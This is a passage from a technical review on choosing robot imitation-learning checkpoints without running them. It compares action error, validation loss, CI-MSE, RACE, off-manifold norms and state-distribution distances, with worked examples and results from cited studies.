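Action error is also unreliable when a state has more than one right action. Suppose half of the demonstrations steer left around an obstacle (action −1) and half steer right (action +1). A policy that always goes left avoids the obstacle, and its squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A policy that outputs the average action, 0, drives into the obstacle, but its squared error is only 1. Squared error therefore ranks the worse policy higher, and absolute error doesn't distinguish the two because it is 1 for both.

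Human demonstrations contain this kind of variety. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) mostly used policies that output a mixture of Gaussians, which can represent several distinct actions. When they switched to policies that predict a single action, performance was much worse on demonstrations from six people. On one two-armed task, the success rate fell by 58% in relative terms.

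### Early evidence against validation loss

The same study, known as robomimic after its software, tested validation loss as a way to choose checkpoints. Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on teleoperated demonstrations of simulated manipulation tasks and ran the checkpoints for 50 episodes each, so they knew which one was best. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 10% to 100% worse than the best one, and so was the final checkpoint. (Cowling cites the range as 50% to 100% "on the robot", but the original range is wider and comes from simulation.)

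They also held out 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10%, in case the validation set had been too small. On Square, where the robot fits a square nut onto a rod, the best checkpoints succeeded in 80.7% of episodes and those with the lowest validation loss in 2.7%. On Transport, where two arms pass a hammer between them, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%.

Part of the gap is luck, since the best checkpoint is the highest of about 40 noisy measurements. If 40 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 80% and each were tested on 50 episodes, the highest measured rate would be about 12 percentage points above the true one. Noise could therefore explain most of a drop near the 10% end of the range, but not most of a 78-point drop.

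The timing of the lowest loss explains the failure better. Validation loss usually reached its minimum between epochs 100 and 300 of a 2,000-epoch run, and the best success rates came much later. In many runs, both the loss and the success rate kept rising. The design of the mixture policies may explain why. Their natural training objective, the negative log-likelihood, heavily penalises overconfidence. During rollouts, however, Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the learned standard deviations with a tiny fixed value, so the robot executed something close to the centre of one component. If a network became overconfident during training, its validation loss would rise without any change in what the robot did. This explanation is inferred from how the policies worked, but it fits the pattern.

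### Four policies on a real arm

Cowling examined the question on a physical robot, an inexpensive arm called the SO-101. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball lying among two red ones and drop it in a basket. The study compared four policy families:

- ACT, a transformer trained from scratch to predict a chunk of future actions, with absolute error as its main loss
- Diffusion Policy, also trained from scratch, with a denoising loss
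- SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model (a network pretrained on images, text and robot data) with a flow-matching loss
- π0.5, a larger model of the same kind, for which only the part that generates actions was fine-tuned

Each family was trained on nested sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, and another 25 were used for validation. Cowling scored 82 checkpoints and compared the scores with 930 rollouts, usually ten per checkpoint at fixed ball positions. The action error was the mean absolute error over the six joints and all the steps the robot would execute before the policy planned again.

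Diffusion Policy appears twice in the results because it was also trained on a copy of the demonstrations that left out the idle seconds before the operator first moved. A negative correlation means that lower error went with higher success.

| Policy | Correlation of action error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
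|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The correlations with success are about the same as those in the next column, which come from simulations where action error could carry no information beyond the amount of data. Cowling simulated the rollouts 5,000 times, giving every checkpoint the average success rate for its number of demonstrations. Action error correlated almost perfectly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, at −0.95 to −0.99.

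A practitioner who is tuning normally has one set of demonstrations, so the last column is the relevant one. Its values are small, differ in sign and are all consistent with zero. The checkpoints being compared differ mainly in their random seed, and each had ten rollouts, so noise may hide a real relation. In Cowling's companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), two tests of the same checkpoint differed by an average of two successes out of ten.

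A comparison across families gave a worse result. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between action error and success over the five rows of the table was +0.90, so policies with lower error generally did worse. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. With only five rows, a random order would be at least this inverted about 4% of the time.

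The families' errors are also averaged over different numbers of steps, 100 for ACT and 24 for Diffusion Policy, and error grows as a policy predicts further ahead. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 have the same horizon, 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. This is closer to a tie in error than to a case where the worse policy has clearly lower error, but relying on error would still have misled anyone choosing between them.

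### Arms that never start

Most of the difference between SmolVLA and π0.5 came from rollouts in which the arm never left its rest position. This happened in 47% of all SmolVLA rollouts and 96% of untrimmed Diffusion Policy rollouts, but never with ACT or π0.5. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time with 200 demonstrations and π0.5 succeeded 73% of the time.

Held-out demonstrations don't include a failure to move, because the operator always moved eventually. The closest they come is the idle stretch at the beginning, where holding still is the correct action. In Cowling's demonstrations, this stretch lasted a median of 2.8 seconds and made up 17.4% of all frames. A policy that fails because it never moves would therefore still match the operator on about a sixth of the frames.

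Trimming those frames from the training data raised the success of matched Diffusion Policy models from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. Their action error on trimmed validation data looked slightly worse than before, but the two validation sets contain different frames, so the errors aren't strictly comparable. Lighting also contributed to the failures, because the tests took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations. When Cowling tested the same untrimmed Diffusion Policy checkpoints in brighter light, the arm started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2. Validation data recorded under the training conditions can't reveal this kind of weakness either.

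SmolVLA's random seeds also differed in how often they failed to start. With 200 demonstrations, four seeds started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, while their action errors differed by about 1%. Action error had almost no relation to how often a SmolVLA checkpoint started (−0.18), but among rollouts that did start, its correlation with success was −0.81, stronger than the overall −0.68. That correlation still pools checkpoints trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, so the amount of data could account for much of it, as it did for the overall correlations.

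### Why validation loss rises while the actions improve

Cowling also scored 700 checkpoints saved during training. ACT's validation loss and action error followed the same pattern, as expected, since the loss is itself an action error. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, whatever the number of demonstrations, and then rose to between two and five times that value. Over the same period, their action error stayed roughly constant when there were few demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, it fell by up to 29% for Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA.

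The loss formulas show how this can happen. Suppose the network receives a demonstrated action with some noise added, and its prediction implies a clean action that is off by d. Since x = αa + βε, the error in the predicted noise is αd/β. For flow matching, the error in the predicted direction is d/(1 − t). Both divisors approach zero as the noise in the input decreases, so a small error in the action becomes a large error in the loss. With β = 0.1, an action that is off by 0.1 gives a noise error of about 1, which is the typical size of the noise itself.

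Early in training, the network has learned only a general way to remove noise from actions. It barely changes a held-out action that has little noise, so its output is nearly right. Cowling explains that after long training on a few demonstrations, the network pulls every input strongly towards actions it saw in training. The correct action for a held-out state isn't one of those, so the network moves a nearly correct input to a slightly wrong place, and the loss magnifies the error. On the robot, the policy starts from pure noise, so there is no nearly correct input to make worse. It produces an action close to one from training, and with more training that action fits the situation better.

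In Cowling's study, early stopping on validation loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run at 10% of its planned length, when action error was up to 41% higher than at the end of training. Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the robot, so the study doesn't show how much stopping early would have lowered the success rate. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) measured success at different training lengths. They trained π0.5 to move a chess king between named squares and ran each model 1,000 times in simulation. With 100 demonstrations, validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the policy never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but the success rate had risen to 10%.

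### What action error is still good for

Cowling's results come from one task and one arm in one laboratory, and each success rate based on ten rollouts is uncertain by about 15 percentage points. The larger limitation for tuning is that the study used a fixed recipe for each policy family, so it didn't test whether action error can guide the choice of hyperparameters. One such choice made a large difference in Cowling's companion study, where π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts when training adjusted only a small set of added weights, and in 130 of 200 when it adjusted the whole action-generating part. The comparison with validation scores left out the failed recipe, so it is unknown whether action error would have predicted its failure. Hussenot and colleagues did include action error in their 2021 comparison of criteria for choosing hyperparameters.

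Too few rollouts probably don't explain the weak correlations. Kripner and Straka ran 1,000 trials per model, so their success rates were accurate to within about three points. After about 79,000 updates, the action error was between 22 and 24 mm for all five training set sizes, from 100 to 10,000 demonstrations, while success ranged from 8% to 48%. Action error therefore didn't distinguish models trained on very different amounts of data in their task, although that was the one thing it did well in Cowling's.

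Cowling recommends action error for finding broken training runs, which stand out from the rest, and for deciding when to stop training. The first use seems sound, because a policy that can't reproduce the expert's actions in the expert's own states has probably learned little, although action error is less reliable when several actions are equally good. The second use is plausible but less certain. Action error did show that Diffusion Policy was still improving when training ended in the runs with 100 and 200 demonstrations. For ACT, however, Cowling cites a community experiment in which success in simulation rose by more than 15% while validation loss changed by only 2%, so a flat loss curve may be a poor reason to stop training.

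How training ends can affect performance more than which checkpoint is chosen. With 10,000 demonstrations, Kripner and Straka took a checkpoint that succeeded in 29% of trials and continued training for the last tenth of the run. Success rose to 60% when they lowered the learning rate to zero over those updates, and to 49% when they kept it constant. Averaging the weights over those updates reached 57%, consistent with what Block and colleagues found on walking robots. Neither lowering the learning rate nor averaging the weights requires a reward or rollouts.

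## Can action error be corrected so that it ranks policies better?

Raw action error gives a mistake during a grasp the same weight as a detour through empty air. It is also measured along the expert's path, even long after a mistake would have taken the robot somewhere else. Three recent metrics are designed to correct these problems using held-out demonstrations. Critical Interval MSE leaves out frames that matter little, the off-manifold norm excludes errors in directions where the expert's own actions vary, and RACE tolerates small errors but penalises large ones for the rest of the episode.

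### Scoring only the critical moments

A robot that picks up a bottle has to line up its gripper precisely, but it can then carry the bottle high or low. Carrying varies a lot between demonstrations and takes up much of the recording, so it accounts for most of the error. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore measure error only in the short stretches that decide the outcome. They compute this metric, CI-MSE, as follows.

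1. A vision-language agent, an AI model that can inspect video frames, looks through each held-out demonstration and marks its critical intervals. Its instructions are the same for every task. They cover the final approach to an object (from about 5 cm before contact), fine positioning near a target (from about 10 cm away) and visibly risky handling. If the demonstrator tried something several times, the agent keeps the last attempt.
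2. The policy's predictions go through the same processing as on the robot. These policies predict a chunk of future actions at every step, so several chunks cover the same moment, and temporal ensembling averages their predictions for it.
3. Dynamic time warping compares the predicted actions with the expert's, but lets each one match an expert action slightly earlier or later. In simulation the limit was one step.
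4. The score is the median squared error over the marked frames.

The "raw MSE" in their comparison is also a median over all frames, so a few very large errors affect it less than they would a mean.

Huang and colleagues tested 27 checkpoints of vision-language-action models in simulation, running each one 20 times on each of 12 tasks. The checkpoints differed in architecture, amount of data, length of training and other settings. The rank correlation with success was −0.87 for CI-MSE and −0.61 for raw error, where −1 is ideal. Choosing the model with the lowest raw error would have given one that succeeded in 10.8% of episodes, while choosing by CI-MSE would have given the best model, π0.5, which succeeded in 53.3%. π0.5 was far ahead of the others, but CI-MSE would still have led to a better choice without it, 1.2 percentage points below the best remaining model, compared with 17.9 points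 below for raw error.

The largest reversal came from five models that differed only in how much of the training data they used.

| Share of training data | Raw error (× 1,000) | CI-MSE (× 1,000) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.58 | 3.05 | 10.8% |
| 40% | 5.69 | 2.90 | 17.9% |
| 60% | 5.61 | 2.91 | 17.5% |
| 80% | 5.91 | 2.89 | 20.0% |
| 100% | 6.02 | 2.91 | 18.8% |

Raw error ranked the five models almost exactly backwards, with a correlation of +0.90 with success rate, while the correlation for CI-MSE was −0.70. The improvement comes mostly from the model trained on the least data, which was the worst of the five. CI-MSE ranked it last, but raw error ranked it first. The order of the other four is largely noise, since success rates measured over 240 episodes per model have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Their CI-MSE values also differ by less than 1%.

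Two other groups of models are closer to ordinary hyperparameter tuning. Across five sizes of the part of the network that outputs actions, raw error and CI-MSE both had a correlation of −0.70. Across six settings of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, the correlation was −0.77 for raw error and −0.94 for CI-MSE. CI-MSE picked the best model in both groups, but its margin over the runner-up was under 0.1% each time, so luck may have helped. When only the length of training varied, raw error already ranked all five checkpoints correctly.

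Most of the gain comes from the critical intervals. Adding them alone to raw error moved the overall correlation from −0.61 to −0.78, while temporal ensembling alone reached −0.67 and time warping alone −0.68. To test whether the intervals help only because the robot moves less during them, Huang and colleagues divided the error by the size of the action. The correlation in the data-scale group remained reversed, at +0.90.

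In further tests, the validation demonstrations and the test episodes differed from the training data in the same way. With objects in new positions, the correlation was −0.88 for CI-MSE and −0.77 for raw error. On skills absent from training, it was −0.69 for CI-MSE and −0.36 for raw error, but both metrics selected a policy 12 points below the best. With new backgrounds and table textures, CI-MSE had a slightly worse correlation (−0.66 against −0.68), but it selected a policy 1.4 points below the best, compared with 12.5 for raw error. Many policies almost never succeeded under the last two shifts, so there were few differences in success rate to rank them by.

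The results on a real Franka arm were more mixed. Huang and colleagues compared four diffusion policies on each of four tasks, once with unseen objects and once in unseen environments. They gave each policy an Elo rating, as in chess, based on which of two attempts got further. CI-MSE's rank correlation with these ratings was better than raw error's in five of the eight comparisons, equal in two and worse in one. CI-MSE selected the best policy in four comparisons, and raw error did so in two. For pouring water in unseen environments, raw error selected a policy rated 223 Elo points below the best one, a gap at which the better policy is expected to win about 78% of pairings.

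For two of the tasks, towel folding and unplugging a charger, different people recorded the training and validation demonstrations. Huang and colleagues suggest that this mismatch in style weakened the results, and three of CI-MSE's four wrong selections were on these tasks. The fourth was on arranging a mouse with unseen objects, which had no such mismatch, so style can't explain all four. With only four policies per comparison, a random ranking would be entirely correct one time in 24.

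### Errors in directions the expert never takes

The off-manifold norm comes from *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025), which studies why diffusion and flow-matching policies sometimes outperform similar networks that predict a single action by regression. On Tool-Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion, flow policies succeeded in 78% of episodes and regression policies in 58%, although their error on held-out expert actions was about the same. Pan and colleagues looked for a measure that would reflect the difference in success rate.

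To score an action a, one finds the k expert states most similar to the current one and places the expert's actions there side by side as the columns of a matrix A. If P projects any action onto the span of those columns, meaning all their weighted sums, then

off-manifold norm = ‖a − Pa‖.

Suppose that in similar states the expert always moved the gripper straight ahead, by 1 to 2 cm. If a policy predicts 3 cm ahead and 0.2 cm to the side, the off-manifold norm of its error is 0.2. The extra distance ahead adds nothing to the norm, since the expert's own actions varied in that direction. The idea is that errors in some directions matter more than others on precise tasks, and that the expert's actions indicate which. Pan and colleagues present this as a conjecture with preliminary support.

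The span is a crude description of what the expert would do. It contains every multiple of the expert's actions, so moving 10 cm ahead, or straight backwards, would also score zero. If k is large enough for the neighbouring actions to span the whole action space, every action scores zero.

Pan and colleagues measured the norm in states slightly off the demonstrated path, reached by adding noise to the executed actions. This tests how a policy behaves after a small mistake, but it requires a simulator or a robot. The flow policies had a lower norm than the regression policies, as hoped. However, the comparison was between types of policy on 32 states of one task, so it provides little evidence about choosing among checkpoints. The later tests against RACE used a version that needs only recorded states.

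### Thresholds and a running product

A policy can recover from some errors but not others. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) proposes a metric that accounts for this by using held-out successful trajectories to estimate how much error is tolerable in each state.

For a recorded state, RACE finds the k most similar recorded states, judged by camera images and the robot's own position readings. It computes the distances between the action chunks taken in those states, and sets the threshold η at a chosen quantile of these distances. Where demonstrations agree closely, as in placing a part, η is small. Where they differ, as in free movement, it is large. If δ is the distance between the policy's chunk and the demonstrated one, the score is

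w = exp(−max(0, δ/η − 1)).

An error up to the threshold scores 1, twice the threshold scores 0.37, and five times the threshold scores 0.02. Within a chunk, δ is the average of only the largest half of the errors, so accurate steps don't hide a brief large error.

Robot actions mix centimetres, angles and joint speeds, so RACE scores each kind separately, with its own threshold. It combines the G group scores into one step score,

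p = −log((1/G) Σ exp(−w)),

which gives low scores somewhat more weight than an average would. With one group, p equals w. The effect is mild when there are many groups: if one of seven joints scores 0 and the rest score 1, p is still 0.78.

Finally, RACE multiplies the step scores together as the trajectory goes on, so Cₜ = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ. One bad step makes every later step count for less, because the policy would probably no longer be in the recorded states. The trajectory's score is the average of C over its steps, and the policy's score is the average over trajectories.

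Suppose a trajectory has 100 steps, one action group and a threshold of 0.2. Policy A has an error of 0.01 at every step except step 20, where its error is 1.0. Policy B has an error of 0.15 at every step. A's score at step 20 is exp(−4), or about 0.018, so its running product is 1 for the first 19 steps and 0.018 for the other 81. A's final score is the average of that product over the trajectory, (19 + 81 × 0.018)/100, or about 0.20. B's final score is 1 because its error never exceeds the threshold.

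| | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.010 | 0.0225 | A |
| Average step score, no running product | 0.99 | 1 | B, barely |
| RACE, threshold 0.2 | 0.20 | 1 | B |
| RACE, threshold 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.13 | A |

The threshold puts B ahead, and the running product widens the gap, but this result can be fragile. In the bottom row, where the threshold is 0.14, B's error is only 7% above the limit, yet the penalty compounds over 100 steps and B falls behind. The score also depends on the timing of a mistake, perhaps more than it should. If A made its large error at step 90 instead, it would score 0.89, although dropping an object near the end can ruin an episode as surely as dropping it near the start.

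Kim and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on Box Cleanup, a simulated task in which two arms put the lid on a box. They added noise to one trained policy, either a little at every step or a lot at the delicate moments, and matched the two noisy versions for average error. Success fell by 4 percentage points with the even noise and by 40 with the concentrated noise. Squared error changed by 2.5% in both cases, while the off-manifold norm changed by 2.5% with the even noise and 2.0% with the concentrated noise. RACE fell by 1.4% and 53%, respectively.

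### How well RACE ranks checkpoints

The main test used eight simulated two-armed tasks. For each task, Kim and colleagues trained flow-matching policies on 500 demonstrations with ten random seeds, saved 12 checkpoints per run and measured each checkpoint's success over 200 episodes. They then ranked the 12 checkpoints by each metric, using the same ten successful trajectories throughout. This report reverses the sign of each metric's correlation with success, so that +1 is ideal.

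| Validation trajectories | RACE | Off-manifold norm | Validation loss | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out demonstrations | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| Successful runs of another policy | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Successful runs with added noise | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.47 | 0.30 |

With held-out demonstrations, RACE's top-ranked checkpoint fell short of the run's best by an average of 8% of the gap in success between the best and worst checkpoints. The average shortfall was 15% for the off-manifold norm, 24% for validation loss and 50% for MSE. RACE ranked the best checkpoint first in 44% of runs, but its top five included the best checkpoint 95% of the time, so it is more useful for making a shortlist than for picking a single checkpoint.

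Two tasks pulled down the average for validation loss. Its correlation was −0.89 on Can Sort and −0.40 on Coffee, but between 0.77 and 0.97 on the other six tasks, where it averaged 0.91 and RACE averaged 0.87. RACE therefore did better on held-out demonstrations because it avoided two failures, which is valuable, since someone without the true reward can't tell in advance which tasks will cause them.

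The results for the other validation sources need more caution. Collecting successful runs requires judging success, which uses a little of the true reward. In the results for runs of another policy, the RACE and off-manifold figures for Can Sort match those for Drawer Cleanup to three decimals, which looks like a copying error.

In a test on four of the tasks, replacing the running product with a plain average lowered RACE's correlation from 0.76 to 0.63. Using one threshold for all states lowered it to 0.42. The state-dependent threshold therefore seems to matter more than the product, much as the critical intervals matter most in CI-MSE. Both focus the score on moments that require precision. Kim and colleagues didn't test CI-MSE, so it isn't known whether RACE or CI-MSE does this better.

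RACE was also tested on a real Franka arm, with ten checkpoints on each of six tasks and 30 trials per checkpoint. On the three tasks that used a diffusion policy, validation loss and MSE reversed the true order of the checkpoints, and the off-manifold norm did little more than separate early checkpoints from later ones. RACE followed the success rates on these tasks, with a correlation of 0.83 for putting an apple in a bowl. On the other three tasks, which used π0.5, every metric was at least moderately useful and RACE was the best.

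Each of these policies trained on only 20 demonstrations of its task, while RACE used 30 more for validation. Someone with 50 demonstrations might do better to train on most of them. The experiments don't show how RACE performs with fewer validation demonstrations.

When applied to recorded trajectories, all these metrics still evaluate policies only in states that a successful run reached. They therefore can't detect a policy that never moves the arm from its rest position, the most common failure in Cowling's study. Cowling proposes checking for this separately by showing the policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, while the arm is still at rest, and seeing whether the predicted actions would move the arm within a second. This check has not yet been tested.

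### Is validation loss better or worse than action error?

Kim and colleagues found validation loss much more useful than MSE in simulation. Cowling reached nearly the opposite conclusion for similar policies, because the policies' validation loss rose from the first saved checkpoint while their action error stayed level or fell.

Kim and colleagues measured the success of every checkpoint. Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the robot, so the evidence that training kept improving the policies is the action error itself. In five of Kim and colleagues' eight tasks, a higher MSE went with higher success. If the same were true of Cowling's arm, falling action error would not mean the policies were improving. But Kripner and Straka's results also support Cowling's warning about the loss. They measured success during training and found the loss misleading when they had 100 demonstrations.

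The validation data probably explain more of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues used simulated demonstrations from an automated generator, and the held-out ones matched the training distribution exactly, whereas Cowling's demonstrations came from a person operating the arm. If a policy has largely memorised its training actions, its loss will be low on near-copies of them and higher on less familiar actions. Kim and colleagues' results support this. When they kept the same checkpoints but replaced the held-out demonstrations with another policy's runs, the correlation between validation loss and success fell from 0.52 to −0.10, and adding noise lowered it to −0.47. Matching the training distribution isn't enough, though, since the loss also failed on Can Sort and Coffee with matching demonstrations.

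The number of demonstrations may matter too, but the evidence is less clear. With 20 demonstrations on a real robot, Kim and colleagues' diffusion policies behaved like Cowling's, and validation loss ranked them backwards. In Cowling's study, however, more data didn't help. The loss of Diffusion Policy rose 3.5-fold during training with 12 demonstrations and 4.7-fold with 200. Kim and colleagues suggest that large-scale pretraining made the loss more reliable for π0.5, but Cowling's SmolVLA was also pretrained, and its loss still at least doubled.

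MSE probably also does badly on policies that sample their actions, because squared error is lowest for a policy that averages the expert's actions, as in the earlier example of steering around an obstacle. MSE can therefore rise as a policy learns to choose one of several good movements. The flow-matching loss doesn't have this bias, since with unlimited data the correct distribution minimises it. This would explain Kim and colleagues' result if their demonstrations contained enough variety, and Cowling's if demonstrations of a simple pick-and-place task contained less. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

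### Who chooses the metric's settings?

These metrics have hyperparameters of their own. If researchers choose the values that make a metric correlate best with success, the selection again depends on the true reward, and the reported correlation is too high for the same reason that an oracle-tuned return is.

Huang and colleagues used an ensembling horizon of 8 and a warping window of 1 for CI-MSE in simulation. When they later varied both settings on the same 27 checkpoints, those values gave the best correlations. They don't say whether they had fixed the values beforehand. Even if they used success rates to choose them, most of CI-MSE's gain would remain, because the correlation is still −0.80 without ensembling and −0.85 without warping. Shifting the critical intervals by up to 40% of their length also barely changed the result.

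RACE depends more on its settings, which include the number of neighbours k and the quantile that sets the threshold. Kim and colleagues compared settings chosen for each task with one set shared by all tasks. Averaged over all tasks and validation sources, the rank correlation was 0.80 with task-specific settings, 0.75 when only k varied by task, and 0.69 with shared settings. Selection regret was 50% higher with shared settings (0.135) than with task-specific ones (0.090). The three RACE correlations in the main results also average 0.80, so those results evidently used task-specific settings. The real-robot tests did too.

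Kim and colleagues give no procedure for choosing these settings from demonstrations alone, so 0.69 is a more realistic expectation for a new task than 0.80. Even 0.69 may be optimistic if they used success rates to choose the shared values. It is still well above the off-manifold norm's average of 0.48 over the same three sources. But the off-manifold norm also has a neighbourhood size to set, and the comparison favours RACE if only RACE's neighbourhood size was adjusted to each task.

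The existing data would allow a cleaner test. One could choose k and the quantile by success on seven of the simulated tasks, apply them unchanged to the eighth, and repeat this for each task. The resulting correlation would show how well RACE works when the target task's reward was not used to tune it.

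## Can a policy be chosen by how closely the states it visits match the expert's?

Running a policy exposes failures that action error can miss. For example, if the arm never leaves its rest position, every state it visits resembles the first seconds of a demonstration. State divergence measures how far the states a policy visits are from those the expert visited. It did best in the 2021 comparison by Hussenot and colleagues.

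### Why matching the expert's distribution matches its return

Suppose every episode lasts T steps. Let d(s, a) be the fraction of steps that a policy spends in state s taking action a, averaged over many episodes. This is the policy's state–action distribution, and its expected return is

J(π) = T Σ d(s, a) r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The policy affects the right-hand side only through d. A policy with the same d as the expert therefore has the same expected return under every reward on states and actions, including one that nobody has written down.

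A near match also gives a guarantee if the reward varies smoothly. Suppose that moving a distance of 1 in the space of states and actions changes the reward by at most L, and let W be the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. Then

|J(π) − J(expert)| ≤ T·L·W.

This follows from an equivalent definition of W, which *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses for training. Under this definition, W is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, among all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The reward divided by L is one of these functions. The bound grows with T, whereas the bound for action error grew with T², because W already includes the states that the policy's mistakes led to.

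State divergence usually leaves out actions, in which case the guarantee covers only rewards that depend on states alone. A gripper closed on a rigid block stays in the same position whether it squeezes gently or hard, so comparing positions would not detect the extra force, even if the reward penalises it. Ni and colleagues accept this restriction in f-IRL, which can therefore use demonstrations with no recorded actions, such as videos. Yang and colleagues compare pairs of consecutive states, which recovers some of the missing information because the change between two states often depends on the action.

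Even a perfect match in state visits guarantees only that the policy's average return equals the expert's. Suppose each step earns 1 in a good state and 0 elsewhere. The expert spends one step of every two-step episode in the good state, while the policy spends both steps there in half of its episodes and neither in the rest. Their state distributions are identical, but the expert always earns 1 and the policy earns 0 or 2. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) sets the stricter goal of matching the whole distribution of returns.

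### From rollouts to a distance

In practice, one compares two finite samples: states x₁, …, xₙ from the policy and y₁, …, yₘ from the expert. Between samples, the Wasserstein distance is

W = min Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yⱼ) μ(i, j),

where c is the distance between two states and μ(i, j) is the amount of probability moved from xᵢ to yⱼ. Each xᵢ has 1/n to give away and each yⱼ must receive 1/m. If the samples are the same size, this amounts to pairing the states one to one as cheaply as possible and averaging the distances within pairs.

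Hussenot and colleagues computed state divergence as follows.

1. Run the policy for ten episodes (fewer than for their other criteria, to save computation) and record the states.
2. Rescale each coordinate of the state to have a standard deviation of 1.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance between each policy state and each expert state.
4. Find the cheapest matching and average the distance over it.

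Ten episodes of 1,000 steps and 11 demonstrations of the same length would give 110 million distances. Computing an exact matching of that size is slow, so the Sinkhorn algorithm finds an approximate one. It minimises Σ c·μ − εH(μ), where the entropy H(μ) = −Σ μ log μ is larger when the matching is more spread out. The algorithm starts from the weights exp(−c/ε) and alternately rescales the rows and columns until they have the right sums. A larger ε makes this faster but spreads each state over more partners.

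Running the rollouts can take longer than comparing their states with the expert's. Ten episodes for each of 500 candidates is 5,000 episodes. At 30 seconds each, they would take a robot about 42 hours, not counting resets. A person who watched them all could often count the successes instead. On real hardware, state divergence is therefore most useful when nobody can watch or when success is hard to judge.

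### When the smaller distance picks the failure

Suppose a robot moves along a line and succeeds if it reaches position 3 or beyond. The expert visits 0, 1, 2 and 3. Policy A visits 0, 1, 2 and 2, so it fails. Only its last state differs from the expert's, by 1, so its average distance from the expert is 1/4 = 0.25. Policy B visits 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so it succeeds, but every state is off by 0.5, which makes its average distance 0.5. Choosing the policy with the smaller distance would therefore select A, even though it fails and B succeeds.

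| Policy | Succeeds | Exact distance | Sinkhorn, very large ε | Sinkhorn, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | yes | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| A: 0, 1, 2, 2 | no | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.0625 |
| B: 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | yes | 0.50 | 1.375 | 0.125 |
| Standing still at 0 | no | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.875 |

The guarantee doesn't prevent this because the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at position 3, so no finite L exists. The distance is an average that gives the decisive last step the same weight as each of the other three. It also penalises B for going further than the expert. The distance does rank the policy that stands still last, so it can identify a complete failure here, even though it misranks the two closer candidates.

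With a very large ε, the approximation matches each state equally with all the expert's states, so policy A scores better than a perfect copy because it stays nearer the middle (fourth column). Subtracting half of each sample's Sinkhorn distance to itself corrects this (last column). Hussenot and colleagues set ε to 5. On Hopper, whose state has 11 coordinates, two unrelated states are about √22, or 4.7, apart after rescaling. Such a pair has a starting weight of exp(−4.7/5), or 0.39, compared with 1 for identical states, so the smoothing was probably substantial.

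### Are the states familiar?

Random network distillation (RND) tests whether a policy stays in states like those in the demonstrations, without matching the two sets. It trains one network on expert states to reproduce the output of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network's error tends to be larger on unfamiliar states because it has had no training on them. Hussenot and colleagues used a fixed network with four layers of 128 units and a trained one with two. They scored each state the policy visited as exp(−error), which is close to 1 for familiar states, and averaged the scores over the episode.

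The score measures whether the states the policy visits resemble the expert's, but not whether the policy visits all the states the expert did. In the example above, policy A and the policy that stands still visit only expert states, so both would score as well as a perfect copy of the expert. Policy B visits none of the expert's exact positions, so it would probably score lower.

Two recent studies use RND to predict whether individual robot rollouts will fail. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, applied it to the policy's image embeddings, the lists of numbers its encoder produces from camera images. They trained it on 10 to 50 successful rollouts instead of demonstrations. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes passed, was 0.67 over five tasks, where guessing gives 0.5.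 It ranged from 0.55 for pushing a T-shaped block to 0.80 for pushing a chair. These figures may be slightly high, because Römer and colleagues chose the best time window and threshold type for each method using results from the same environments. Flagging a rollout only when the policy's actions were also highly uncertain raised the average to 0.78, since a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar state. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports an average best balanced accuracy of about 0.76 in simulation for a group of scores that includes RND.

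### What counts as close?

Every distance between distributions depends on a distance between single states, and the choice of that distance can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose that in demonstrations of a walking robot, the standard deviation is 0.02 radians for tilt and 0.5 metres per second for speed. One policy leans 0.1 radians too far, and another walks 0.5 metres per second too slowly. In raw units, the leaning policy is closer to the expert (0.1 against 0.5). Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes it five times further away than the slow one (5 against 1). This rescaling suits tasks where the expert held the tilt steady for a reason, but it also magnifies differences in coordinates that just happened to vary little.

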